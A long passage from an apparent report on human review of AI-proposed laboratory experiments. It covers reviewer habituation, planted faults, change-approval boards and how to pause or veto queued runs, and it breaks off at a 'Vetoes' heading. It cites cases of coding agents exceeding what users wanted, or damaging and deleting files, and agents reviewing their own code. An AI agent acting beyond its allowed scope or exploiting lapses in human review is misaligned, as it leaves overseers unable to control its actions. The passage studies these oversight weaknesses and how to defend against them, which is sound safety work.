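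Software should pick the sample at random, because a reviewer who chooses what to check will pick experiments that look odd, and the triggers already cover many of those. The check can happen the day after the run, when it delays nothing and the reviewer can see the raw data. An image of a droplet with no detected outline would have revealed the backlight problem at once, whereas the proposal looked fine. A check after the run can't save that experiment, but it can stop the same fault from spoiling later ones.

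If a check finds a fault, the laboratory should look for the same fault in earlier runs and write a trigger or a hard limit for it. One fault in 249 checks raises the upper limit on the fault rate from 2% to about 3%. The count restarts with a new supplier, instrument or model version, because the old sample was taken under conditions that no longer apply.

Similarly, Alves and colleagues suggest occasionally giving every reviewer some randomly chosen cases. A system that sends the hardest cases to the best reviewer makes that reviewer's record look worse than a colleague's. The random cases allow a fair comparison and provide fresh data for retraining the system.

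## Keeping reviewers from approving by habit

The savings in the last section assumed that a reviewer catches 60% of faults, no matter how many proposals they have already reviewed. No published study seems to have measured this rate in a self-driving laboratory. Most of the evidence comes from studies of programmers reviewing the work of AI coding agents, and in those studies the programmers caught far less than 60% of faults.

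The closest laboratory measurement tests how well experts diagnose experiments that have already failed. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a test in which biologists wrote out 52 protocols they had used and made three questions from each by introducing a realistic mistake and describing the bad result. Twelve other scientists with PhDs then tried to work out what had gone wrong, and a score of only 36.4% put an expert at the 80th percentile. The questions were deliberately hard, but these experts at least knew there was a mistake to find. The team behind *AutoLabs*, a system that plans chemistry experiments, tested it with three non-expert users but told them not to volunteer corrections, so that test can't show what they would have caught.

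### How programmers review AI agents

In August 2026 Anthropic made an automated check the default on several plans for its coding agent, Claude Code, instead of a prompt before each command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) explains the change and reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not have run even if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped it. The share was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

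Anthropic had a reason to publish these figures, since its automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had little to lose, because none of them was working on their own code. The drop over a session may not all be fatigue, since Anthropic doesn't say that it placed the dangerous prompt at random, and people who click through quickly may be the ones who reach 50 prompts. Still, even the early figure of 17% is very low for a command that was meant to look dangerous. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported that the automated check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and said the check should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

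Outside the experiment, Claude Code users reject 3% of single prompts and 39% of plans. Some of that gap probably arises because users pay more attention to plans, but plans and prompts also differ in stakes and in how often they are wrong. A user may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach. Most prompts concern routine, safe commands, so rejecting 3% of them could be about right.

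When few proposals are faulty, the approval rate is almost useless for judging how carefully someone reviews. In a laboratory where 2% of proposals are faulty, a perfect reviewer approves 98% and a reviewer who never reads anything approves 100%. Hospitals have the same difficulty interpreting how often doctors override the warnings that appear when they prescribe a drug. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of these warnings. Doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of them, depending on the study, and experts who checked the overrides judged between 29.4% and 100% of them appropriate.

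Changes in a reviewer's behaviour over time can reveal approval by habit. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes that AI agents proposed to public software projects. Between each person's early and late reviews, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and requests for changes halved. Comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of a reviewer's experience to 0.79 in the last.

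The agents may have improved, since their makers updated them during the study, and better code would get more approvals and need fewer comments. The team had no direct measure of code quality to check this. Approvals of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months, which rules out a general rise in leniency but not better agents. The better argument for habit is that a reviewer's accumulated experience predicted approval, while the calendar date hardly did. If better agents were the whole explanation, the date should have mattered more. However, 28% of the reviewers became stricter.

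Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, planted defects in code so that they did not have to judge its quality. They gave 36 programmers six tasks each with a coding agent, and in two of the six the agent's code contained a defect that the visible checks did not catch. The participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 on the others, although part of the difference is the time it takes to make the repair.

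Dissanayake and colleagues also planted defects that made the checks fail visibly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The sample of 11 is very small, but if the pattern holds, a visible failure keeps a reviewer alert for a very short time.

### Why attention lapses

#### Rare faults

Psychologists have studied a simpler version of the reviewer's problem, in which people look for a target in a cluttered picture. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people miss a much larger share of targets when targets are rare. Untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when at most 10% of pictures contain one, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

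Experts are prone to it too. In *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases*, researchers slipped 50 cancer cases and 50 healthy ones into a hospital's normal screening over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers during normal screening, compared with 12% of the same cancers in a session where half the cases had cancer.

How often each kind of target appears may matter more than how often targets appear overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes an airport-scanner game in which players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If 2% of a laboratory's proposals are faulty and the faults are of ten equally common kinds, each kind appears about once in 500 proposals.

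People miss rare targets partly because they stop concentrating. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) bases the conclusion in its title on a study of 60 people. Other misses are slips of the finger, and in some experiments people corrected them when they could change their last answer. Scanning a picture takes seconds and little reasoning, so the percentages won't carry over to someone reading a reaction plan, but the tendency to miss rare targets probably will.

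#### Repetition

Research on clinical alerts suggests that repetition does more harm than a heavy workload. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed three and a half years of records from 112 clinicians. For each additional reminder per patient visit, clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a given reminder. Each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated earlier ones for the same patient reduced acceptance by another 10%. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, and clinicians did not gradually stop responding to newly introduced reminders.

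An optimizer that keeps proposing near-duplicates is a problem for the reviewer as well as for the search, because each page looks like the last one the reviewer approved.

#### Reviews designed for speed

Sometimes the organization is more responsible for rubber-stamping than the reviewer is. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the health insurer Cigna used software to flag claims whose diagnosis did not match the treatment, and that its doctors signed the denials in bulk without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 denials took ten seconds. A monthly scorecard recorded how many cases each doctor had handled. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and said the system was meant to speed up payment of routine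 claims.

Even a well-rested reviewer could not review a claim in 1.2 seconds. Laboratory reviewers would also approve work without reviewing it if they were given a list of 96 recipes with one "approve all" button, particularly if managers measured only how quickly they cleared the list.

### Two hundred proposals a week

Suppose a laboratory's program submits 200 proposals a week and 2% of them, or four, are faulty. A fresh reviewer catches 60% of faults. That rate falls linearly to 18% at the 51st proposal of a sitting and then stays there. The relative drop is about the same as among Anthropic's testers, but the linear decline is an assumption. The last column starts from the testers' 17% instead of 60%.

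| How the laboratory divides the reading | Faults caught per week, starting at 60% | Faults caught per week, starting at 17% |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 in one sitting | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 40 a day in one sitting | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| 40 a day in two sittings | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| 40 a day in four sittings | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| Only 40 flagged proposals, eight a day, containing three of the four faults | 1.7 | 0.5 |

Spreading the work over the week nearly doubles the number of faults caught. Splitting each day's reading in two helps a little more, and a further split adds almost nothing. If the number of proposals had no effect on attention, as Ancker and colleagues found for the number of patients, the reviewer would catch 2.4 faults in the first column and 0.7 in the second under any schedule that covers all 200. Whether or not the number of proposals affects attention, the reviewer's starting rate matters more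 than the schedule.

The approach in the last row catches as many faults as reviewing 40 a day in one sitting, with a fifth of the reading, but only if the triggers find three faults in four. With four faults a week, even a reviewer who never tired and always caught 60% of them would miss at least one in 87% of weeks, so a laboratory can't rely on review alone to stop faults it cannot tolerate.

### Countermeasures

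#### Fewer, larger decisions

Case reports give a better reason to ask people less often about bigger things than the 39% rejection rate for plans. That rate is the most quoted argument, but for the reasons above it is weak evidence. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents damaging, deleting or leaking files, or being open to such misuse. Human review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had switched the prompts off. The team attributes this to the number of prompts, which can reach hundreds in a session.

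Their alternative lets the agent work freely while the file system holds back all changes until the user has reviewed them together and accepted or discarded them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before, with fewer interruptions for the user. In eight of 11 tasks with a hidden harmful side effect, the agents noticed and undid it. In the other three, the change was still waiting for the user's decision, but the team did not test whether real users would have spotted the harm. A chemist can't discard a reaction that has already run, so a laboratory can use this approach only for steps before the instrument starts, such as a simulated run or a queue that nobody has released.

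The information reviewers see when making a larger decision also affects how well they decide. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compared a detailed log of an agent's actions with a summary of their combined consequences. Reviewers who saw the summary decided faster, understood more and approved fewer unsafe actions, though the study was too small to be sure of the drop in unsafe approvals. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy.

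Approving a larger unit at once is therefore worthwhile when it gives the reviewer a single question to think about, such as whether 12 minutes at 120 °C belongs in the allowed region. Approving 50 unrelated recipes with one signature is more like Cigna's system.

#### Planted faults

Airports in many countries have to test their baggage screeners by projecting fake weapons into the X-ray images of real bags. Screeners who spot a fake learn at once that it was a test, and those whose monthly scores fall too low go back for training. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends the same for people who oversee AI agents.

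Planted targets also seem to make people better at finding real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls. One display in ten contained a T. Adding 50 displays that always contained a T, and telling the students the answer afterwards, raised the share of real targets they found. False alarms stayed below 2.2%. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, detection improved mainly for the kind that appeared more often in the planted displays. The planted displays appeared to work by making targets seem common, not by giving feedback alone.

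A laboratory should therefore plant a variety of the mistakes it sees. Two examples from the Ginkgo campaign are an overfilled well and a plate missing most of its ingredients. If every planted mistake is a misplaced decimal point, reviewers will get better at checking decimal points but not at catching other mistakes.

Planting ten faulty proposals a week among the 200 real ones would raise the share of faulty proposals from 2% to almost 7% and take the reviewer 50 minutes, at five minutes each. After four weeks the laboratory would have 40 tests. If the reviewer caught 24, the catch rate would be 60%, give or take about 15 percentage points. This rough estimate would replace a guess in the formula for deciding which experiments to escalate. The software must remove every planted proposal after review, whatever the decision, so that it can't reach an instrument or stay in the program's list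 of pending experiments.

The evidence for planting comes from studies that used pictures and letters. Nobody seems to have tested whether planting makes reviewers better at reading experimental plans, though it would still measure how well they read them.

#### Rotation and independence

Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and auditing anyone who approves a long run of proposals without an objection, but they tested neither. Rotation would help if habit builds up over months of reviewing the same agent, which their data suggest but do not establish. However, replacing a bored expert with a novice could easily let more errors through. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study of programmers, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%. Two or three people who know the chemistry could take turns weekly without that risk.

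Audits of long runs of approvals need a sensible threshold. When 2% of proposals are faulty, there is a 36% chance that 50 in a row are all sound, so a run of 50 approvals is not suspicious. The chance falls below 5% only at about 149 in a row. In the example, a reviewer who never objects approves all 200 proposals in a row every week, while a careful reviewer reaches 149 much less often.

Another option is to have two people check each item, which doubles the reading. Becker and colleagues report mixed results from visual searches, with one study finding fewer misses and another finding no improvement.

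*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends that reviewers should not benefit from their own approvals. That is difficult in a small laboratory, where the reviewer is usually the scientist waiting for the results. A colleague from another project could at least review the planted faults and the most expensive experiments.

#### A prediction before the machine's

Reviewers who see the program's prediction first tend to judge whether it sounds reasonable. The laboratory can instead show the conditions alone, ask the reviewer to enter an expected yield, and then reveal the model's prediction, for example 56%, give or take 12 points. If the reviewer entered 15%, at least one of the estimates is wrong, and it is worth finding out which before the run.

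Researchers call such devices cognitive forcing functions. They are meant to stop people from accepting wrong AI advice by making them think about the problem before or while they receive it. Dissanayake and colleagues' results fit this idea. Participants who caught the defects left the keyboard alone for 62% of the task, compared with 43% for those who missed them, which suggests that the first group read and thought more. But that study did not test a forcing function, and nobody seems to have tried one on laboratory proposals.

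A question put to reviewers has to suit the fault it is meant to catch. Predicting the yield won't reveal a mislabelled bottle. For a plate of protein recipes, the reviewer could list from memory the ingredients each well needs, then compare the list with the file. This check would have exposed the Ginkgo plate that held only glucose and ribose.

Another option is to change the question reviewers answer. In one experiment described by Becker and colleagues, people chose the item that looked most like the target instead of saying whether a target was present, and the extra misses of rare targets disappeared. When another team later had participants choose an item this way and then say whether it was a target, the extra misses returned. A reviewer could similarly name the most doubtful of the ten experiments in a batch, and a colleague could check that one. This would add one check per batch,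 nearly always of a sound experiment.

#### Limits on the rate of review

A limit on reviews per hour is easy to enforce, but the evidence for it is indirect. Anthropic's testers did worse after 50 prompts, which is a reason to keep sittings short. In the example, reviewers catch about one more fault every three weeks when a sitting is cut from 40 proposals to 20.

Slowing people down does not by itself make them look harder. Wolfe and colleagues made searchers wait before answering, but they still missed rare targets more often than common ones. A minimum reading time is still useful for detecting skimming. If each review should take at least five minutes, a reviewer can finish at most 12 an hour, so somebody is skimming if the log shows 40, let alone the 3,000 an hour that Cigna's average works out to.

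The laboratory also has to decide in advance what happens to proposals above the limit. If they simply wait, they will pile up. In Yu and colleagues' study, the median time between a proposed change and its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, probably because of growing backlogs. If the software approves the surplus automatically, the limit only hides the rubber-stamping. The surplus can wait while the instrument runs experiments that the campaign limits already cover. If there is a surplus every week, the laboratory is requiring more individual approvals than its reviewers can give.

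## What software teams learned from change-approval boards

Companies that run large computer systems have long required approval for more changes than anyone can read carefully. Many had a committee, called a change-approval board or change advisory board, decide which changes to live systems could go ahead. Researchers have surveyed software workers about these boards since at least 2014, so there is more evidence about them than about any form of approval in a self-driving laboratory.

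### How a change reaches the board

Suppose an engineer wants to upgrade the database behind a bank's payments. The engineer files a request that describes the change, its risks, the proposed time and how to undo it. A change manager checks the request and puts it on the board's agenda. The board usually includes the change manager, technical experts and people from departments that depend on the system. They approve, reject or postpone the upgrade, often at a weekly or fortnightly meeting. If they approve it, engineers carry it out in the agreed slot, and somebody checks afterwards whether it worked.

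IT service management, the discipline of running an organization's computer systems, has three classes of change, and only some changes need the full procedure.

| Class | Who approves it | Software example | Laboratory counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Someone authorizes the procedure once, in advance | Adding a user account by a documented routine | An experiment within approved campaign limits |
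| Normal | A manager or the board, before each change | The database upgrade | A new material or a wider temperature range |
| Emergency | A few people at short notice, with a fuller review afterwards | Closing a security hole that attackers are using | Changing a campaign at night to save its samples |

Many organizations don't use these classes well. *The New Change Management*, from the market research firm Forrester, found that a significant share of the companies surveyed still sent every change to a board, whatever the risk.

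### What the surveys found

The best-known evidence comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research group that joined Google Cloud in 2018. DevOps is a set of practices for developing and operating software together. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* reports a survey of almost 1,000 people, mostly engineers and managers, about how their teams release software. A statistical method sorted their answers on four measures into groups of similar performance, and the best and worst groups differed widely.

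| Measure | Elite performers (20%) | Low performers (12%) |
|---|---|---|
| How often the team releases changes | Several times a day, on demand | Once a month to once every six months |
| Time from finished code to live use | Under a day | One to six months |
| Time to restore service after a failure | Under an hour | A week to a month |
| Changes that cause a failure needing a fix | 0–15% | 46–60% |

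The group's earlier surveys had already produced evidence against boards. In their 2018 book *Accelerate*, Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim reported that approval by outsiders was associated with slower delivery, less frequent releases and slower recovery, and had no correlation with the share of changes that failed. They concluded that such approval "simply doesn't work to increase the stability of production systems", as quoted by Kosli, a vendor of compliance software. By 2018 the research programme had run for five years and gathered more than 30,000 responses, according to DORA's *State of DevOps 2018*.

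In DORA's 2019 survey, respondents whose organizations required formal approval by a board or senior manager for significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. The absolute difference is smaller than that ratio may suggest, because only 12% of the sample were low performers. If half the respondents had such a process, about 17% of that half would be low performers, compared with 7% of the rest.

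DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes. One sentence in the 2019 report describes heavy approval as "negatively correlated with change failure rates", which would mean fewer failures, but this contradicts the surrounding text and is probably a mistake. Respondents who clearly understood their approval process, whatever its form, were 1.8 times more likely to be elite performers.

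The finding about speed follows almost automatically from how speed was measured, since a team whose board meets once a week can't get finished code into use within a day. The finding about failures is more informative, because boards exist to prevent failures.

DORA also proposed that boards could cause failures by slowing approval. Teams then save up changes and release them together, and a large release is more likely to break something. The survey data fitted this explanation. In the running example, a board that met weekly would have to approve 336 half-hour experiments at once to keep the instrument busy, and reading them at five minutes each would take 28 hours.

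### Could the boards be working anyway?

These results are correlations from a one-time survey, and some teams may have adopted boards because they were already struggling. DORA notes that organizations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals.

Suppose 30% of changes fail at companies with old, tangled systems and 20% fail elsewhere. If only the companies with tangled systems set up boards, and the boards prevent a third of their failures, their failure rate falls to 20%. A survey would then find no link between boards and failures, even though the boards work.

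DORA checked whether industry, company size and years of experience could explain its results, but those checks don't account for how fragile a team's systems already were. The group recruited people through mailing lists, social media and word of mouth, so the sample leaned toward teams that already knew about DevOps. The link between approvals and performance was also statistically significant only at the 5% level, while most others in the model were significant at 0.1%.

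Other sources offer similar but inconclusive evidence. Forrester found no correlation between sending every change to a board and either failure rates or service availability. Effective change management did correlate strongly with availability, so Forrester recommends reforming the practice rather than dropping it. Puppet and CircleCI's *2020 State of DevOps Report* links effective change management to automated testing and less rigid approval, but both companies sell automation.

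Britain's Financial Conduct Authority reviewed about a million technology changes at financial firms. The firms' change-approval boards had approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some had rejected none in 2019, according to sysdesign-wiki, a collection of notes on system design. The site treats a 100% approval rate as proof that a board filters nothing, but engineers may fix or withdraw weak requests before the meeting. A laboratory can't judge a reviewer by approval rate alone either.

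The regulator also found that firms with smaller, more frequent releases had more successful changes. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* lists modern architecture and automated infrastructure among the other contributors to success. Firms with all of these would probably have fewer failures whatever their approval process.

On balance, there is good evidence that change-approval boards slow software teams down, but much weaker evidence that they prevent no problems. Still, after several surveys, nobody seems to have found a benefit that would justify the delay.

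### Larger changes are harder to review

Research on code review supports small units more directly, because it looks at what reviewers catch. Google advises its engineers that 100 lines is usually a reasonable size for a change and 1,000 lines is usually too large. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) cites this advice and two studies, by dos Santos and Nunes (2017) and Baum and colleagues (2019), in which reviewers were less effective on larger changes.

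Review also tends to work less well when a change spreads more widely through the code. According to *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), Bosu and colleagues found in 2015 that a smaller share of review comments were useful when a change touched more files. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compares reviews that caught a security defect in Google's Chromium OS with reviews that missed one. Of nine factors that separated the two groups, the number of directories (folders of code) the change touched was the best predictor. The odds of catching the defect fell by about a quarter for each unit increase (odds ratio 0.76).

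Reviewers pay less attention to the later files in a long code change, according to studies cited in *Does Order Matter?* (2026). A laboratory that asks for approval of a long list of experiments could put the riskiest ones first.

Mixing unrelated work makes review harder still. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that reviewers can miss a critical edit hidden among irrelevant ones. It also cites a study of Mozilla, which makes Firefox, in which 54% of reviews missed bugs in code that was then approved, so keeping changes small won't be enough to make review reliable.

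Nearly all of this evidence is observational, and large changes may be harder in other ways. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018) describes a controlled experiment in which developers reviewed about 100 lines across seven files, with three planted faults, either as one mixed change or as separate changes. Those who reviewed separate changes reported fewer false positives but found no more of the planted faults. The whole change was already within Google's recommended size, so splitting it may have helped little.

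### AI-written code

AI coding tools have made large changes easy to produce. DORA surveyed nearly 5,000 people for its *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), and respondents who relied more on AI reported faster delivery but also more failures and rework. A year earlier, more AI use was associated with slower delivery and more failures. DORA hypothesizes that some of the failures and rework come from larger batches of code, which are harder to review.

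Teams that worked in small batches saw a greater benefit from AI in product quality and reported less friction in their work. Their members felt a smaller gain in personal effectiveness, probably because much of that feeling comes from producing a lot of code quickly. DORA also tested whether heavy AI use reduced the harm from failures, for example by helping teams fix them sooner, and found no sign that it did.

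DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) draws on the same survey and warns that AI can produce code faster than manual review can handle. In its hypothetical example, a company goes from 50 releases a year to 56, and its failure rate rises from 5% to 6%. If each failure stops the service for four hours at $100,000 an hour, failures cost the company about $1.34 million a year, up from $1 million.

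More recent figures suggest that teams are learning to handle the failures but still have a growing queue of unfinished work. Confident Commit (2026), in *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*, analysed more than 22 million automated build and test runs from August 2026. Success rates on teams' main code had recovered from a five-year low, but most teams were still not shipping faster, and unfinished work was piling up. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and managers, sponsored by a company that sells AI code review, in which 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivery.

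In the same survey, 47% said their organizations relied on AI agents to review code those agents had written. A laboratory that lets the same model design and check its experiments takes a similar risk.

### What a laboratory can borrow

#### Small units

In software, a small change is quick to read and limited in what it can break. In a laboratory, a plan that is quick to read can still allow many experiments. The page of limits in the running example has seven entries but allows 200 experiments. The research on code review supports a short, coherent page like that one, while the research on releases supports running only a few experiments before someone looks at the results. A laboratory can do both by approving the page once and allowing the experiments in batches.

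Similarly, a batch of 96 recipes that vary two settings over a regular grid may be easier to review than ten unrelated experiments, so the number of experiments is a poor guide to how hard they are to review.

#### Automated checks and standing approval

DORA's *Streamlining change approval* recommends having a teammate review each change, with automated tests to catch bad changes early. It also warns against sending all changes through the same process. Some limits can apply even after a colleague has approved a change, as hard limits do in a laboratory. For example, a software team can block any change that would raise computing costs past a threshold.

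Standing approval for standard changes is the software equivalent of approving a campaign by its limits. Because it depends on knowing that the procedure is routine, a laboratory should grant it only after the procedure has worked several times under individual review. A new supplier or instrument should return the procedure to individual review. Escalation triggers can then pick out the unusual cases.

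Emergency changes need more care, because a team tired of waiting can call anything urgent. DORA advises making the ordinary process fast enough to handle emergencies too. In a laboratory, anyone should be able to stop a run or cool a reactor without approval, but continuing a campaign outside its limits should count as an override.

#### Close colleagues

DORA argues that people far removed from a change may not understand its implications. This is consistent with the Chromium OS study, in which reviewers were more likely to catch a security defect if they had often reviewed the same file, or if they and the code's author had often reviewed each other's work. The best reviewer for most experiments is therefore probably someone who knows the reaction and the instrument.

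Hazards are the main exception to having someone close to the work review it. A chemist on the same project may know the reaction well but not the rules for storing a toxic gas, so a safety officer should review new hazards.

#### Failures that nobody can undo

Software teams can accept some failures because they can usually reverse them. They can release a change to a few users first, watch for errors and restore the old version if needed. Elite teams restore service in under an hour. The case for light approval depends heavily on this ability to reverse failures.

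If 2% of 200 half-hour experiments are faulty and the laboratory can repeat them, it loses two hours of instrument time. If each of those four faults uses up an enzyme that took a month to purify, the laboratory loses four months of work. It can rely on fast recovery instead of careful approval only in the first case. Fast recovery is also no substitute where a fault could injure someone.

Automated tests also cover less in a laboratory. Software teams can run a program thousands of times before release, but chemists run an experiment because they don't know its result. They can simulate the robot's movements, run the protocol with water, or try a reaction at small scale first. But a small trial may mislead, as the Ginkgo plates did about protein yield.

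#### A smaller job for the committee

DORA would keep the boards but stop them from approving individual changes. The boards would instead help teams coordinate, improve the process and make decisions that trade business risk against speed. A laboratory's safety committee could similarly decide which procedures count as standard, set the limits for each class and meet every few months to review the faults found by random checks. When faults increase, the committee will probably respond first by requiring more signatures. DORA warns that in software this creates a vicious cycle of longer delays and larger batches. Before adding signatures, the committee should find out whether a new hard limit would have caught the faults.

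## Pausing, editing and vetoing queued experiments

An approved experiment usually waits in a queue before it runs, and a person can still change or cancel it there. Stepping in costs more once the experiment has started.

### From proposal to measurement

| State | Where the experiment is | What a person can still do | Cost of stepping in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | On the reviewer's page | Approve, reject, amend or question it | Reading time |
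| Approved | Signed, but not yet sent to an instrument | Withdraw the signature | Almost none |
| Queued | On the instrument's list | Edit, move or remove it | Almost none, if the program fills the gap |
| Running | In the instrument | Pause, stop or abort it | Instrument time and perhaps the sample |
| Measured | In the data | Exclude the result or repeat the run | The whole experiment |

The queue is the last point at which a reviewer can easily change or cancel an experiment. Bluesky is software that runs experiments at large X-ray facilities, and its queue server holds a list of programmed procedures called plans. According to Bluesky's *Using the Queue Server*, people and programs can add, move, replace or remove waiting plans at any time. The running plan is not part of the queue, so clearing the queue does not stop it. The guide also warns that list positions are unreliable while the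 queue is running. If a reviewer vetoes "number 3" just as the next run starts, the software may remove the wrong experiment. A veto button should therefore send the experiment's unique identifier.

Shutting down the AI does not stop the instruments either. Bluesky's *Introduction* explains that the queue server can finish its list without any user, and that operators can restart a failed control program without disturbing the experiment. This is useful at night, but if a worried reviewer switches off only the AI, all the approved experiments will still run.

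### Pausing, stopping and aborting

Bluesky offers two kinds of pause. A deferred pause lets the plan continue to the next checkpoint, a point from which it can safely restart. An immediate pause stops the motors at once, and if the operator resumes, the software repeats the work done since the last checkpoint. The operator can also end a paused plan in several ways, and similar terms have different effects in different software.

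IvoryOS, a web interface for self-driving laboratories, has its own commands, described in its *Run behavior*. AlabOS, which runs the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, also has its own, described in *AlabOS* (Fei, Rendy and colleagues, 2024).

| Command | What the software does | Possible surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Bluesky: stop | Cleans up, ends the plan and records a success | Partial data look complete |
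| Bluesky: abort | Cleans up, ends the plan and records an abort | The queue server puts the plan back at the front |
| Bluesky: halt | Ends the plan without cleaning up | Equipment stays as it was |
| IvoryOS: stop pending | Finishes the current iteration, then cleans up | The current experiment still runs to its end |
| IvoryOS: stop current | Finishes the current action and skips the rest, including cleanup | Heaters may stay on |
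| AlabOS: cancel | Drops a waiting task, or has a running task shut itself down | The result depends on the task's shutdown code |

In Bluesky's queue server, someone who aborts a dangerous plan must also remove it from the queue, or it will run first when the queue restarts. In IvoryOS, someone who stops a hot reaction with "stop current" has to turn off the heater separately.

ChemOS 2.0 helped run the search for organic laser materials. *UniLabOS* (2025) describes ChemOS 2.0 as an operating system that coordinates communication, data and instructions among a laboratory's modules, and Fei and colleagues write that it connects calculations, Bayesian optimization and equipment. Neither description covers interrupting a run, so a laboratory with this kind of software should test what a pause does on each device before relying on it.

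Software can also pause itself. In an example from Bluesky, a scan stops when the X-ray beam's current falls below 2 and resumes when it rises above 3. The gap keeps the scan from stopping and starting repeatedly when the current hovers around one value.

### What a pause costs

Chemistry continues while the equipment is paused. In the running example, A turns into B and B decays into C. If the two rate constants at 85 °C are k₁ = 0.25 and k₂ = 0.06 per minute, the yield of B after t minutes is

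k₁ / (k₁ − k₂) · (e^(−k₂t) − e^(−k₁t))

which gives 63% after the planned nine minutes. If a reviewer pauses the run for 20 minutes with the mixture still hot in the reactor, the yield drops to 23%.

Some experiments can't be paused and resumed because the sample is melting or ageing. For these, Bluesky lets the writer of a plan remove its checkpoints, so that a request to pause aborts the plan.

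Even a sample that survives may need manual work before the run can continue. According to Agilent's *Pausing the run*, a pause stops the shaking station on its automated systems, and an operator must restart it before continuing. If someone moved a plate during the pause, they must also enter its new position in the software. Instrument software from NIST, the US standards institute, handles timed waits more sensibly by counting the time spent paused toward the wait, so a ten-minute wait doesn't become longer.

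#### Pausing a four-stage line

The A-Lab makes inorganic powders in four main stages. According to Fei and colleagues, it weighs and mixes up to 16 samples at a time, heats them in four box furnaces that hold eight samples each, then grinds and X-rays them one by one. Suppose a batch takes two hours to weigh and mix, a furnace run takes 12 hours, and grinding and X-raying each take 15 minutes per sample. The furnaces would then limit the lab to 64 samples a day.

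A reviewer sees an X-ray pattern that suggests a mislabelled bottle. The four furnaces have been running for 1, 4, 7 and 10 hours, and the next batch is half weighed. Checking the bottle takes two hours.

| What the reviewer stops | Furnace time lost | Output lost |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the furnace runs | 22 hours of heating wasted, 8 hours idle | 20 samples |
| Weighing only, with no weighed samples in reserve | 1 hour | Less than 1 sample |
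| Weighing only, with eight weighed samples in reserve | None | None |
| X-rays only | None | None, after about 4 hours of catching up |

Stopping everything for two hours loses seven and a half hours of output and ruins 32 samples. Even if the bottle was mislabelled, stopping saves nothing, because the furnaces would have stood idle during the check anyway and the reviewer can abort the runs afterwards. Stopping the runs at once makes sense only if the heating itself is dangerous, for example because the wrong powder could release a toxic gas.

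AlabOS lets an operator pause a single device, which then receives no new tasks. Agilent's software has a similar option that finishes the plates already in the system and admits no new ones. Pausing a shared instrument for too long can still hold up the samples waiting for it. Fei and colleagues warn that samples pile up when a task holds equipment for too long, and they give priority to unloading the X-ray instrument because the next sample can't enter until the previous one leaves.

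### What the algorithm must do afterwards

#### Edits and interrupted runs

As with an amended proposal, the program should store an edited experiment's yield with the conditions that were run, and keep the original conditions as a proposal that never ran.

The same applies to pauses. The interrupted reaction above spent 29 minutes in the reactor. If the program stores its 23% yield as the result of a nine-minute reaction, the model will learn that some of the best conditions so far are among the worst. Bluesky has an experimental setting that records the time of every pause and resumption. Bluesky's *Run Engine Manager API* counts a stopped plan as successful, so an optimizer should not rely on exit status alone and should treat "stopped" as incomplete. Control System Studio's *Queue Server*, an operator's screen for the same software, lists each finished plan's parameters, user and status,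 which helps a person find such cases.

Zhang and colleagues suggest recording proposals, safety checks, commands and results as separate linked events. Someone could then tell whether a proposal was bad, an action was blocked or a device was broken. Each case calls for a different correction to the model.

#### Vetoes

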